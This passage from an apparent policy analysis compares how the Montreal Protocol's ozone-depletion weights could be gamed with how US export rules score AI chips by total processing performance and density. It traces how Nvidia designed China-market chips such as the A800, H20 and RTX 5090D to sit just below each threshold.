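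| Choice | CFC-11 (tonnes) | CFC-12 (tonnes) | CFC-113 (tonnes) | Treaty total | Total with 2018 ODPs | Share of original damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 2,400 | 2,135 | 100% |
| Halve each chemical | 500 | 500 | 250 | 1,200 | 1,068 | 50% |
| Keep all the CFC-113 | 400 | 400 | 500 | 1,200 | 1,097 | 51% |
| Give up CFC-11 | 0 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,200 | 933 | 44% |
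| Give up CFC-12 | 1,000 | 0 | 250 | 1,200 | 1,203 | 56% |
| Make only CFC-113 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,215 | 57% |

A country that protects its electronics industry has to cut the other two chemicals by 60 percent, and the damage still falls by almost exactly half. Even the worst choice in the table, which triples the output of CFC-113, leaves 57 percent of the original damage.

The effect is larger when measured only on the tonnes that are replaced. A company that replaces 800 tonnes of CFC-12 with 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113 keeps its treaty total at 800, but the damage rises 39 percent, from 584 to 810. The market could plausibly have shifted this way, since the Geneva scientists had noted high growth in CFC-113 and other chemicals outside the main pair.

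### Why halons got their own group

The two halons in the Geneva scientists' table made up about 1 percent of the total tonnage but about 12 percent of the ODP-weighted total, roughly as much as CFC-113. Any mistake in their weights would therefore have a large effect on a shared total.

Scientists were unsure of those weights. The US draft of November 1986 had given halon-1211 and halon-1301 the same ODP, 10. Five months later the Geneva group put halon-1211 at 3 and called both halon figures provisional. It added that the values would rise if chlorine in the stratosphere increased. (The 2018 value for halon-1211, 6.9, lies about midway between the two early guesses.)

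One delegate also objected that UNEP's governing council had authorized talks only on CFCs, and Tolba agreed to ask for a wider mandate. According to Reinstein, the Soviet Union and the United States wanted to keep using halons to put out cockpit fires in military aircraft.

As late as July 1987, UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol on [Chlorofluorocarbons] [and Other Ozone-Depleting Substances]* (1987) would have required countries to add all controlled substances into a single total. It also included a separate freeze on halons, in square brackets to show that it was unsettled. An alternative text would have delayed the freeze, or the decision on it, until after a scientific review in 1990, citing a need for more data on halons' uses, emissions and ODPs. The final treaty put halons in a separate group. It only required their total to stay at its 1986 level, starting in 1992, while CFCs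 had to fall by 20 percent and then by half.

The documents don't attribute the separate group for halons to any one reason. The uncertain weights, the military interest and the lack of alternatives for some uses all favored separating them from CFCs. The separation also kept the largest errors in the weights out of the CFC total. If CFCs and halons had shared a limit, a country could have replaced 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 with 333 tonnes of halon-1211 and reported almost the same total. By the 2018 values, the halon would have done 2.3 times as much damage as the CFC-11 it replaced.

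Inside the halon group, that kind of trade was legal. Suppose a country gives up 100 tonnes of halon-1301 and makes 333 tonnes of halon-1211 instead:

| | 100 tonnes of halon-1301 | 333 tonnes of halon-1211 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty ODPs (10 and 3) | 1,000 | 999 | None |
| 2010 scientific ODPs (15.9 and 7.9) | 1,590 | 2,631 | About 66% more |
| 2018 scientific ODPs (15.2 and 6.9) | 1,520 | 2,298 | About 51% more |

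The country stays within its limit but destroys half to two-thirds more ozone. The opposite switch would reduce the damage by about a third or more but earn the country no extra credit.

There appears to be no documented case of a country or company exploiting this error or the smaller ones among CFCs. The opportunity was limited for halons because the two chemicals have different uses. Halon-1211 mostly goes into portable extinguishers, and halon-1301 into systems that flood a whole room or engine bay with gas. There was also little time, since the freeze began only in 1992 and later amendments ended halon production in industrial countries at the start of 1994, except for essential uses. The treaty's figure for halon-1211 also did not look wrong when companies were making their plans. Some companies may have moved toward an underweighted chemical for ordinary commercial reasons, but the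 extra damage would have been unintended.

### Ways round the limits

The July 1987 draft of the Montreal Protocol would have exempted any product or mixture that contained less than a certain share of a controlled substance, provisionally 20 percent. That would have created a threshold much like the ones for AI chips. A supplier could have diluted a CFC to 19 percent, sold five times as much of the mixture and escaped the limit. Negotiators removed the exemption before governments signed the treaty, and under the final definition a listed chemical counts whether it is alone or in a mixture.

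The calculation excluded finished goods such as aerosol cans, refrigerators and fire extinguishers (UNEP, *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group*, 1988). The chemicals inside them counted toward the consumption of the country that filled them, so a country could lower its own figure by importing filled cans. If the exporting country also had a limit, this only moved consumption from one country's total to the other's, but countries outside the treaty had no limit. Reinstein negotiated for trade restrictions on CFCs and, in stages, on products that contained them or needed them in manufacture, because he wanted countries such as South Korea to see no commercial advantage in staying out. Nearly every country eventually joined the treaty.

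#### Feedstocks and other exemptions

The feedstock gap exists because the *Montreal Protocol*'s definition of production excludes any amount used entirely to make other chemicals. A tonne of carbon tetrachloride used this way adds nothing to a country's total, even if far more of it leaks than negotiators assumed. Manufacturers generally choose these chemical routes for their cost, raw materials and patents. Changing the ODP would not close the gap, because the treaty multiplies the ODP by the tonnes it counts, and it counts none of the feedstock.

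A note under the list of weights in the 1986 US draft offered the start of a solution, because it allowed for revising the weights according to the share of production actually emitted. On that principle, feedstock could have carried a small weight rather than none. But governments would have needed reliable estimates of leaks from each type of plant, and companies would have had a reason to understate their leaks.

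Methyl bromide, a fumigant that kills pests in soil and stored crops, is exempt when used to treat goods in quarantine or shortly before shipment. UNEP's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* excludes these amounts from the totals of developing countries. This is also a gap in scope, but a deliberate one, since countries use the treatments to keep foreign pests out. Recycled chemicals don't count as production either, which makes sense because they were counted when first produced. In the 1990s, some smugglers exploited this rule by labeling new CFCs as recycled, which was fraud and therefore a violation rather than a gap in scope.

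#### Unlisted substances

A chemical counts toward the weighted total only if it is listed in an annex. In February 1987, Canada proposed a more automatic system. A chemical would be reviewed for regulation once its weighted contribution passed 0.5 percent of the global limit, and controlled immediately once it passed 2 percent. By delegates' estimates at the time, methyl chloroform contributed 6.7 percent and carbon tetrachloride probably more than 2 percent. Both would have qualified for immediate controls under Canada's proposal, but the 1987 treaty did not include them.

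Governments added both chemicals in London in 1990, along with a group for the remaining CFCs. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*, which covers the London meeting, includes a call to widen the treaty this way. The annexes in *The Montreal Protocol* (2019) give three members of the new CFC group, CFC-13, CFC-111 and CFC-112, an ODP of 1.0 each. Someone in London suggested adding every form of trichloroethane, one of which is methyl chloroform. Reinstein turned to the industry representatives behind him, who said that another form, with the same atoms arranged differently, had no effect on ozone and quite different uses.

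The same argument continues over dichloromethane and other very short-lived gases. Africa Eco News' *Differences over interpretations of the Montreal Protocol dominate key talks* reports that many developing countries question whether the treaty covers these substances, while developed countries point out that they have ozone depletion potential. A company that switched to a chemical because it was unlisted, without reducing damage to the ozone layer, would be gaming the list of chemicals rather than the ODP formula.

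#### The CFC-11 made in secret

In 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, since 2012, although reported production was close to zero. The next year, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced a rise of about 7,000 tonnes a year to eastern China, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Emissions later fell substantially in eastern China and worldwide.

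This was a violation that no change to the weights could have prevented. Scientists detected it by measuring the air, a check that didn't depend on what countries reported.

### A tax based on ODP

From 1990 the United States also used ODP to tax ozone-depleting chemicals. The excise tax on each pound was a base rate multiplied by the chemical's ODP. The base rate started at $1.37, so the tax was $1.37 a pound on CFC-11 and about $1.10 on CFC-113. By 1995 the base rate was $5.35. Congress exempted feedstocks, as the treaty did, and also exempted halons in 1990 and taxed them lightly for the next three years. At the full 1990 rate, the tax on halon-1301 would have been $13.70 a pound.

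The tax gave companies a reason to cut even when they were below their legal limits, and a stronger reason to cut chemicals with higher ODPs. Because it used the treaty's ODPs, which contained errors, it charged too much for CFC-12 and too little for halon-1211. Raising the base rate makes these mischarges larger, whereas tightening a cap reduces the effect the errors can have. The tax also made new CFCs much more expensive than untaxed smuggled ones, which made smuggling more profitable.

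### Why phase-out made the weights less important

Countries have rarely changed the weights. In October 1988, legal experts had to fill in the ODP of halon-2402, which was still listed as "to be determined." Without it, countries could not calculate the halon group's total. Scientists recommended 6.0, and the treaty's members accepted it the following year. The scientists also had new figures for CFC-114 and CFC-115 by then, and one delegation wanted to consider them at the same time, but the Ozone Secretariat's text of Annex A still lists the original values of 1.0 and 0.6.

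The protocol's members lowered the ODP of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6 at their seventh meeting, in 1995. Methyl bromide is alone in its group, so the change reduced each country's baseline and current total by the same proportion. A country whose use was frozen at a baseline of 1,000 tonnes of methyl bromide could still use 1,000 tonnes. In a group of several chemicals, by contrast, changing one chemical's weight would help some countries and hurt others.

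What reduced the effect of the errors was the falling limit. If C is a country's cap, w is a chemical's treaty weight and s is its scientific ODP, the real damage D from a mix that uses up the whole cap must lie between

C × (lowest s/w) ≤ D ≤ C × (highest s/w).

For CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-113, s/w runs from 0.73 for CFC-12 to about 1.01 for CFC-113. A country with a cap of 2,400 ODP-tonnes can therefore do as much damage as 1,752 to 2,430 tonnes of CFC-11, depending on its mix. The worst mix is 39 percent more harmful than the best at every cap above zero, but the absolute difference shrinks with the cap, from 678 tonnes at 2,400 to 339 at 1,200, 68 at 240 and none at zero.

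The original treaty would have capped CFC totals at half their 1986 level and halon totals at their full 1986 level, so countries could have gone on trading halon-1301 for halon-1211 indefinitely. The London meeting of 1990 replaced the 50 percent cut with a full phaseout of CFCs. Reinstein credited the original limits with pushing industry to develop the necessary substitutes. UNEP's *Success in the making* (2012) reports that consumption of ozone-depleting substances had fallen by about 98 percent by 2011.

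The planned phaseout probably also weakened the incentive to exploit the weights. A company that built a CFC-113 plant to take advantage of a favorable ODP would have had only a few years to earn back the cost. The phaseout could not undo the effect of the mixes of chemicals that countries chose in the early years, and some of those gases are still in the stratosphere. The weights still matter for HCFCs, which developing countries continue to make and use under a falling limit that reaches almost zero in 2030.

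## How total processing performance and performance density define a controlled chip

The Montreal Protocol's annexes list a weight for every chemical they control, but the US control list has no comparable table of chips. Its entry for AI chips, 3A090, relies on a formula for total processing performance (TPP), and companies calculate each product's score themselves.

The original formula, in the October 2022 rule, used a quantity called "bits x TOPS," where TOPS stands for trillions of operations per second. Companies complained that the rule did not define an operation and that the industry had no consistent definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) agreed and replaced the quantity with total processing performance (TPP) in its October 2023 rule. It had considered publishing a practitioner's guide but decided a simpler calculation would be better. CSET describes TPP as extremely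 similar to the old measure, with more detail to help companies comply.

### The TPP formula

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second at its theoretical peak. In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Multiplying two grids of numbers, the main work of an AI model, takes many of these operations. To fill one cell of the answer, the chip multiplies each number in a row of one grid by the matching number in a column of the other and adds up the products. Multiplying two 4-by-4 grids takes 64 operations, because the answer has 16 cells, each needing four products. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, report that Nvidia added specialized circuits called Tensor Cores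 to its chips in 2017. Each Tensor Core could do all 64 operations in one tick of the chip's clock.

The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The speed on a data sheet is therefore usually 2 × MacTOPS, so TPP is that speed multiplied by the bit length. Bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Longer numbers are more precise but take more circuitry and memory.

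Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020, has 432 Tensor Cores. Each can do 256 multiply-accumulate operations per tick on 16-bit numbers, and the clock runs at up to 1.41 billion ticks per second:

432 × 256 × 1.41 billion ≈ 156 trillion per second.

Doubling this gives the 312 trillion operations per second on Nvidia's data sheet, so the A100's TPP is

312 × 16 = 4,992.

The H100, two years newer, performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

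989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

These are theoretical peaks, and real programs rarely keep every circuit busy.

### Why the formula includes bit length

Most AI chips work faster on shorter numbers. The speeds below are Nvidia's published peaks, in trillions of operations per second.

| Bit length | A100 speed | A100 speed × bits | H100 speed | H100 speed × bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 19.5 | 1,248 | 67 | 4,288 |
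| 16 | 312 | 4,992 | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| 8 | 624 | 4,992 | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| 4 | 1,248 | 4,992 | – | – |

If BIS counted only operations, the A100 would score four times as high at 4 bits as at 16, and a chip without a 4-bit mode would look much weaker than it was. Multiplying by bit length removes this distortion, because each halving of the bit length doubles the speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a similar distortion in "Huang's law," a popular account of Nvidia's progress that mixes 16-bit speeds with speeds for formats as short as 4 bits. Its growth rate is nearly double the one they calculated.

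The cancellation is exact only if speed doubles when the bit length halves. Circuits that multiply short numbers are much smaller than those for long ones, so a designer who cared mainly about 4-bit work could more than double the speed. A chip three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 would have 50 percent higher total processing performance at 4 bits.

As CSET explains, a company has to calculate a score for every bit length, for both integer (whole-number) and floating-point (decimal) operations, and the highest is the chip's total processing performance (TPP). An exporter therefore can't report the A100's 64-bit score of 1,248 to get under a threshold.

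Data sheets often include a second, higher speed for "sparse" data, in which many of the numbers are zero. Nvidia's data-center chips since the A100 can skip multiplications by zero when at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero. This doubles the advertised speed, but only for models that developers have adapted to fit the pattern. TPP uses the "dense" speed, with no zeros skipped. On the sparse figures, the H100 would score 31,664 instead of 15,832.

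### Performance density

A threshold on total processing performance (TPP) alone cannot stop a buyer from replacing one strong chip with several weaker ones. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added performance density, which is TPP divided by the applicable area, in square millimeters, of the chip's die, the piece of silicon that holds its circuits. BIS wrote that the new measure "prevents the workaround of simply purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" that together would match a restricted one. In its press release *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS also wrote that the density threshold "is designed to preempt future workarounds."

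Suppose a designer divides the A100 into three equal chips. The A100's die measures 826 square millimeters, so its density is

4,992 / 826 = 6.04.

Each smaller chip has a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and an area of about 275 square millimeters. Its performance density is still 6.04 because dividing the chip reduces performance and area by the same proportion. BIS can therefore control all three chips by setting a much lower TPP threshold for dense chips.

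Applicable die area includes only logic dies, which do the calculating, and only those with non-planar transistors. These transistors rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat, and manufacturers typically use them in processes of 16 nanometers or below. CSET reports that Thea Rozman Kendler, then a senior Commerce Department official, clarified that the whole area of such a die counts, including its caches (small stores of data next to the calculating circuits). A designer can therefore lower a chip's density by enlarging its caches, but not by adding separate stacks of memory, which do not count.

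CSET suggests another reason for the density test. Officials probably wanted to lower the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, but that change alone would also have restricted gaming chips and discontinued data-center chips. Density is a rough measure of how modern a chip is, since better designs and manufacturing processes fit more calculation into each square millimeter. These improvements usually also make a chip more energy-efficient and cheaper to train models on. Nvidia's V100 from 2017 has a die almost the same size as the H100's, but an eighth of the density.

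### The map of 3A090

3A090 combines the two measures, with stricter treatment in part a than in part b. Part a covers a data-center chip with either

- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

Part b covers a data-center chip with either

- a TPP from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and a density from 1.6 to just under 5.92, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 to just under 5.92.

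A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more can also fit the last of these descriptions, but it belongs in part a. With TPP running down the side and density across the top, the rules form a map:

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | Free | Free | Part b | Part a |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | Free | Part b | Part b | Part a |
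| 4,800 or more | Part a | Part a | Part a | Part a |

"Free" here means free of 3A090. Another rule may still require a license, for example because of who the buyer is.

Part a chips are the ones that need a regular license for China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for certain chips. This made approval more likely for those chips but did not change the definition of a controlled chip.

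BIS considers part b chips less powerful but still good enough for a "sufficiently well-resourced actor" to train large AI systems. Under the 2023 rule, a company with a written purchase order from China notifies BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead or needs a license. Exporters can't use this route for military buyers or uses.

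The next table places four Nvidia data-center chips on the map, using the company's published speeds and die sizes.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | Free |
| A30 | 2,640 | 826 | 3.2 | Part b |
| A100 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Part a |
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Part a |

The A100 is slightly above both of the main thresholds for part a, a TPP of 4,800 and a performance density of 5.92. BIS may have chosen these numbers with that chip in mind, though it does not state this in the rule. The A30 uses the same die as the A100 with part of it switched off, which lowers both its TPP and its performance density.

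Exporters can't always check a chip this easily. CSET analyzed more than 100 chips but couldn't calculate the performance density of some because it couldn't find their die area.

### How much silicon a chip needs to escape

For a given TPP, a larger die means a lower density. The smallest area that keeps a chip out of a region of the map is its TPP divided by the density at which the region begins. A data-center chip with a TPP just under 2,400 must have a density below 3.2 to be free, so it needs more than

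2,400 / 3.2 = 750 mm².

The same arithmetic gives the other minimum areas:

| TPP | Area to move from part a to part b (mm²) | Area to be free (mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 270 | 500 |
| Just under 2,400 | 405 | 750 |
| 2,400 | 405 | 1,500 |
| Just under 4,800 | 811 | 3,000 |
| 4,800 or more | Impossible | Impossible |

The die area a chip needs to be free of control doubles when TPP reaches 2,400, because the density limit falls from 3.2 to 1.6. No manufacturer can meet that requirement with a single die. Standard chipmaking equipment projects circuit patterns onto silicon in fields of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. Del Sozzo and colleagues note that Nvidia's dies had often come close to this size limit before the company began joining two dies in its Blackwell chips in 2024. An 858-square-millimeter die with a density below 1.6 has a TPP below about 1,373, and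 joining two dies of that size would raise that maximum to only about 2,745. In practice, a free data-center chip with one modern die has a TPP below 2,400, and it needs a die almost as large as the equipment allows to get near that figure.

These limits make some substitutes for an H100 much more expensive than others. Seven chips, each with a TPP just under 2,400, would together slightly exceed the H100's TPP, but they would need at least 5,250 square millimeters of silicon, more than six times as much as the H100. Ten chips with a TPP of 1,583 each would match it with no extra silicon, because chips below 1,600 can have the same performance density as the H100. The density test therefore only partly achieves its stated purpose, since it deters buyers from combining medium-performance chips but not very low-performance ones, although linking many chips has other drawbacks.

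Across much of the range of TPP and performance density, part b separates uncontrolled chips from those that need a regular license. But a chip with a performance density of 6 goes straight from uncontrolled to part a when its TPP rises from 1,599 to 1,600.

### The data-center test

The map applies to chips designed or marketed for data centers. A chip that is neither is not controlled at any performance density if its TPP is below 4,800. If its TPP is 4,800 or more, it falls under part a, but the exporter can use the notification route instead of applying for a regular license. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming chip with a TPP of about 5,285, falls into this second group.

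A chip counts as a data center chip if its maker either designs or markets it for data centers. CSET expects officials and lawyers to judge this from the chip's features, such as a socket for high-bandwidth connections, and from press releases and data sheets. For example, a chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a density of 8 can go to China without a license under 3A090 if its maker designs it for gaming and sells it only to gamers. If the maker also advertises it for servers, it needs a regular license.

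The Montreal Protocol also exempts particular uses, such as methyl bromide for quarantine treatment. That exemption depends on what the buyer does with the chemical, whereas the data-center test depends on how the manufacturer designs and advertises the chip. A buyer who puts gaming chips in a data center therefore does not change the chips' classification.

BIS introduced the test to keep 3A090 from covering more and more consumer chips as they improved. The test may only postpone the problem, because the 4,800 threshold is fixed. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the dense 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center chips doubled every 1.43 years. Even if gaming chips improve at half that pace, the successor to a chip with a TPP of 2,400 today would reach 4,800 in about three years.

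A related entry, 4A090, covers computers and circuit boards that contain a controlled chip, so an exporter cannot avoid the rules by installing the chip in a server first. The entry applies only to general-purpose computers. BIS does not put a DNA-sequencing machine in that category, for example, even if it contains a controlled chip.

### Checking a chip's score

A laboratory can identify CFC-11 in a sample, and anyone can then look up its ODP. TPP is harder to check from outside, especially for a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. CSET notes that foundries lack the technology to screen design files for TPP and density, so they rely mainly on what customers tell them.

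A chip's TPP can also change after the silicon leaves the foundry. If a packaging company combines several dies in one chip, their TPPs add up. A single-die chip may end up with a lower TPP than its bare die, because companies often reduce performance during testing and packaging.

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to investigate any order for a product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) acknowledged that this was not enough, since chips with fewer transistors could also meet the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a product above the thresholds. Some contracts could also prevent foundries from examining design files.

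BIS therefore reversed the burden of proof. When a foundry or packaging company exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that it belongs in part a and is for data centers. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* ties the definition of these chips to the 16/14-nanometer manufacturing process. A company can overcome the presumption in several ways, for instance if BIS has approved the chip's designer. BIS prefers to test for manufacturing process and transistor count because they are easier to verify. A foundry knows which process it used and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging company. Neither measures performance directly, so the presumption also covers many chips below the TPP and density thresholds.

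The November 2026 rule made this presumption harder to overcome. It narrowed the options for chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Neither that summary nor the Bureau of Industry and Security's overview lists any change to the TPP and density thresholds for individual chips, so the October 2023 thresholds appear to remain in force.

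## How chipmakers have designed products to stay under the thresholds

Since October 2022, Nvidia has designed at least nine products for China to stay under limits in US export controls. It has reduced different chip specifications each time the US government changed which ones it measured.

### The A800, the H800 and the interconnect test

Under the original version of 3A090, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controlled a chip only if it reached both a score of 4,800 on the measure that later became total processing performance (TPP) and an interconnect bandwidth of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a table of the new entries by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, describes this bandwidth as the combined rate, in both directions, "to or from integrated circuits other than volatile memories." The working memory beside an AI chip is volatile (it loses its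 contents without power), so BIS counted traffic between processors but not between a processor and its memory.

In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that it wanted to hold back Chinese supercomputers as well as AI. Both depend on connecting many chips, so BIS had reason to care about links between processors. It also asked for comments on whether to control a broader or different set of chips.

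The A100's direct links to other chips run at 600 GB/s, exactly the limit. By November 2022, a month after BIS issued the rule, Nvidia was selling the A800, an A100 with its links cut to 400 GB/s. For the H800, which followed in 2023, Nvidia cut the H100's 900 GB/s to 400. Neither chip lost any TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon as basically identical to the originals, though Nvidia also slowed the H800's 64-bit arithmetic, which matters for scientific simulation but hardly for AI. (The rule also covered chips that a buyer could program to reach 600 GB/s, so Nvidia could not comply just by shipping A100s with slower settings.)

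Slow links can delay training because the chips have to exchange results after every step. Engineers can avoid much of the delay by having the chips calculate while data is still moving. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly trained models on a few thousand H800s and made up for the slow links by changing how it divided the work. The cut in link speed therefore seems to have added to DeepSeek's engineering work more than it reduced its computing power.

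The 2022 test controlled only chips above both thresholds, so a designer could avoid it by staying below either one. Nvidia chose the one that mattered less to its customers. BIS could have kept both thresholds and controlled any chip above either one, but that would probably have covered the switches that route ordinary data-center traffic, which have very fast links and do little arithmetic.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect test and, according to its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), worked extensively with its technical advisory committees on the new criteria.

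### The H20, L20 and L2

After October 2023, Nvidia could make the links as fast as it liked but had to reduce processing performance. It prepared three data-center chips for China. The table uses Nvidia's published 16-bit speeds, in trillions of operations per second, and the areas of the dies the chips are built on.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Nearest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
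| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 119.5 | 1,912 | 609 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 96.5 | 1,544 | 295 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

All three chips fall outside 3A090, but each is within 4 percent of a threshold that would put it in 3A090.b. Each chip is near a different threshold, so this is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The H20 uses the same large die as the H100 but runs at 15 percent of the H100's peak speed. It needs the large die to stay under the density threshold. If Nvidia had put the same performance on a die half the size, the density would have been about 5.8 and the chip would have required a notification to BIS. A buyer needs almost seven H20s to match one H100's TPP, and therefore almost seven times as much advanced silicon.

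Nvidia did not cut the H20's other features. The table compares it with the H100 and with the chip designed for the earlier rule.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,832 | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Interconnect bandwidth (GB/s) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 |

The H800 has full processing power but slow links to other chips, while the H20 has fast links but reduced processing power. The H20 also has more and faster memory than the standard H100, which makes it good at running trained models.

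### Gaming cards

The only threshold for gaming cards is a TPP of 4,800, and the RTX 4090 exceeded it at about 5,285. For the RTX 4090D, Nvidia reduced the number of processing cores from 16,384 to 14,592, which lowered TPP by 11 percent to about 4,707.

With the next generation, Nvidia made a narrower cut. It advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second, a "sparse" figure that counts skipped zeros. Halving that to get the dense speed and multiplying by 4 bits gives a TPP of 6,704. The advertised figure for the Chinese version, the RTX 5090D, is 2,375, so its TPP is

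2,375 / 2 × 4 = 4,750.

The total processing performance of Nvidia's 5090D is 1 percent below the threshold. Nvidia reduced only the chip's AI arithmetic performance and kept the same memory and number of general-purpose cores as the 5090, so games should run about equally well on both.

The RTX 4090D and the L20 use the same die design, but the 4090D can have about two and a half times the TPP because Nvidia sells it for gaming. If Nvidia marketed it for data centers, its density of 7.7 would put it in part a.

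*Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites reports that some Chinese AI systems use Nvidia's RTX 3090 and 4090 gaming cards. Nvidia's software stops these cards from exchanging data directly with one another, which slows large jobs. But in June 2024 the startup Tiny Corp. released modified software that removed this limit on the 4090. Because software restrictions can be removed this way, BIS has good reason to count what a buyer could program a chip to do.

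### The 2025 limits on memory and interconnect bandwidth

BIS first restricted memory sold separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe a 2024 rule that controls high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked type that most AI chips use, if its bandwidth exceeds 2 GB/s per square millimeter of package. The rule doesn't apply to memory packaged with a processor, so a Chinese company could buy fast memory as part of an H20 but not the most advanced memory on its own.

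In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. AMD's MI308, another chip for the Chinese market, needed a license too. The government sent this requirement directly to the companies and did not change the thresholds in 3A090. The H20's TPP and performance density were still low enough to avoid a license under those thresholds, but officials restricted it because of its memory and interconnect bandwidth, which the thresholds don't measure.

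Nvidia's next designs stayed under the new memory bandwidth limit of 1,400 GB/s. In August 2025, Reuters reported that the RTX 6000D had a bandwidth of 1,398 GB/s. Nvidia had already brought the RTX 5090D's TPP under a separate threshold, and that same month it introduced a second version with the same AI speed but with memory bandwidth cut from 1,792 to 1,344 GB/s.

According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, US officials approved the H20 for export only in limited quantities, and Chinese regulators banned imports of both the H20 and the RTX 6000D, apparently to encourage sales of domestic chips.

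### The January 2026 limits on existing chips

The case-by-case license review that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in January 2026 covers only chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. Nvidia had designed chips to stay under earlier limits, but in this case officials probably set the TPP limit to fit an existing chip, since the MI325X falls just below it.

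A chip must be under both limits to qualify, so a designer can't offset a high TPP by slowing the memory. This avoids the mistake of the 2022 test. The limits would also have excluded the B30A, a rumored cut-down version of Nvidia's B300 that the Trump administration refused to let the company export in late 2025. If the B30A had half the B300's performance, as news reports suggested, its TPP would have been about 28,000.

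Nvidia could design a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 to stay under the threshold, but the chip would not meet the rule's other conditions. A chip qualifies only if customers in the United States could already buy it when BIS published the rule. The exporter must report how many units it has shipped to US customers, along with the chip's TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, memory capacity and peak power use. It must also explain any change in these specifications since launch. A separate limit ties exports to US sales of the same product, so a chip made only for China could not be exported there.

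An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States then has to test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory can have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It chooses the sample and confirms that the chips don't exceed the specifications in the application. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time, which suspends the exporter's access to case-by-case review until the exporter finds another.

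The definition of memory bandwidth may leave one loophole. BIS counts all traffic between the processor and its memory chips, wherever they are, unless the exporter has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth. This policy does not limit interconnect bandwidth, so a designer could in principle lower the counted memory bandwidth by moving some memory to the far side of an interconnect. Nobody can use this loophole at present, because a newly designed chip would not qualify.

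The conditions make the policy work more like the annexes of the Montreal Protocol, which list existing chemicals, because a chipmaker cannot design a new product to qualify. The drawback is that a closed set of chips goes out of date. If Nvidia introduces a data-center chip with a TPP of 5,000 in 2027, BIS will presumptively deny a license for China, even though the H200 has three times the TPP and gets case-by-case review. Chipmakers can still avoid the license requirement by designing new chips that stay below the 3A090 thresholds and the 2025 bandwidth limits.

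AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation under the policy in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, and then stopped shipping them. Nvidia's interim chief executive gave no reason, but Beijing had restricted imports, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

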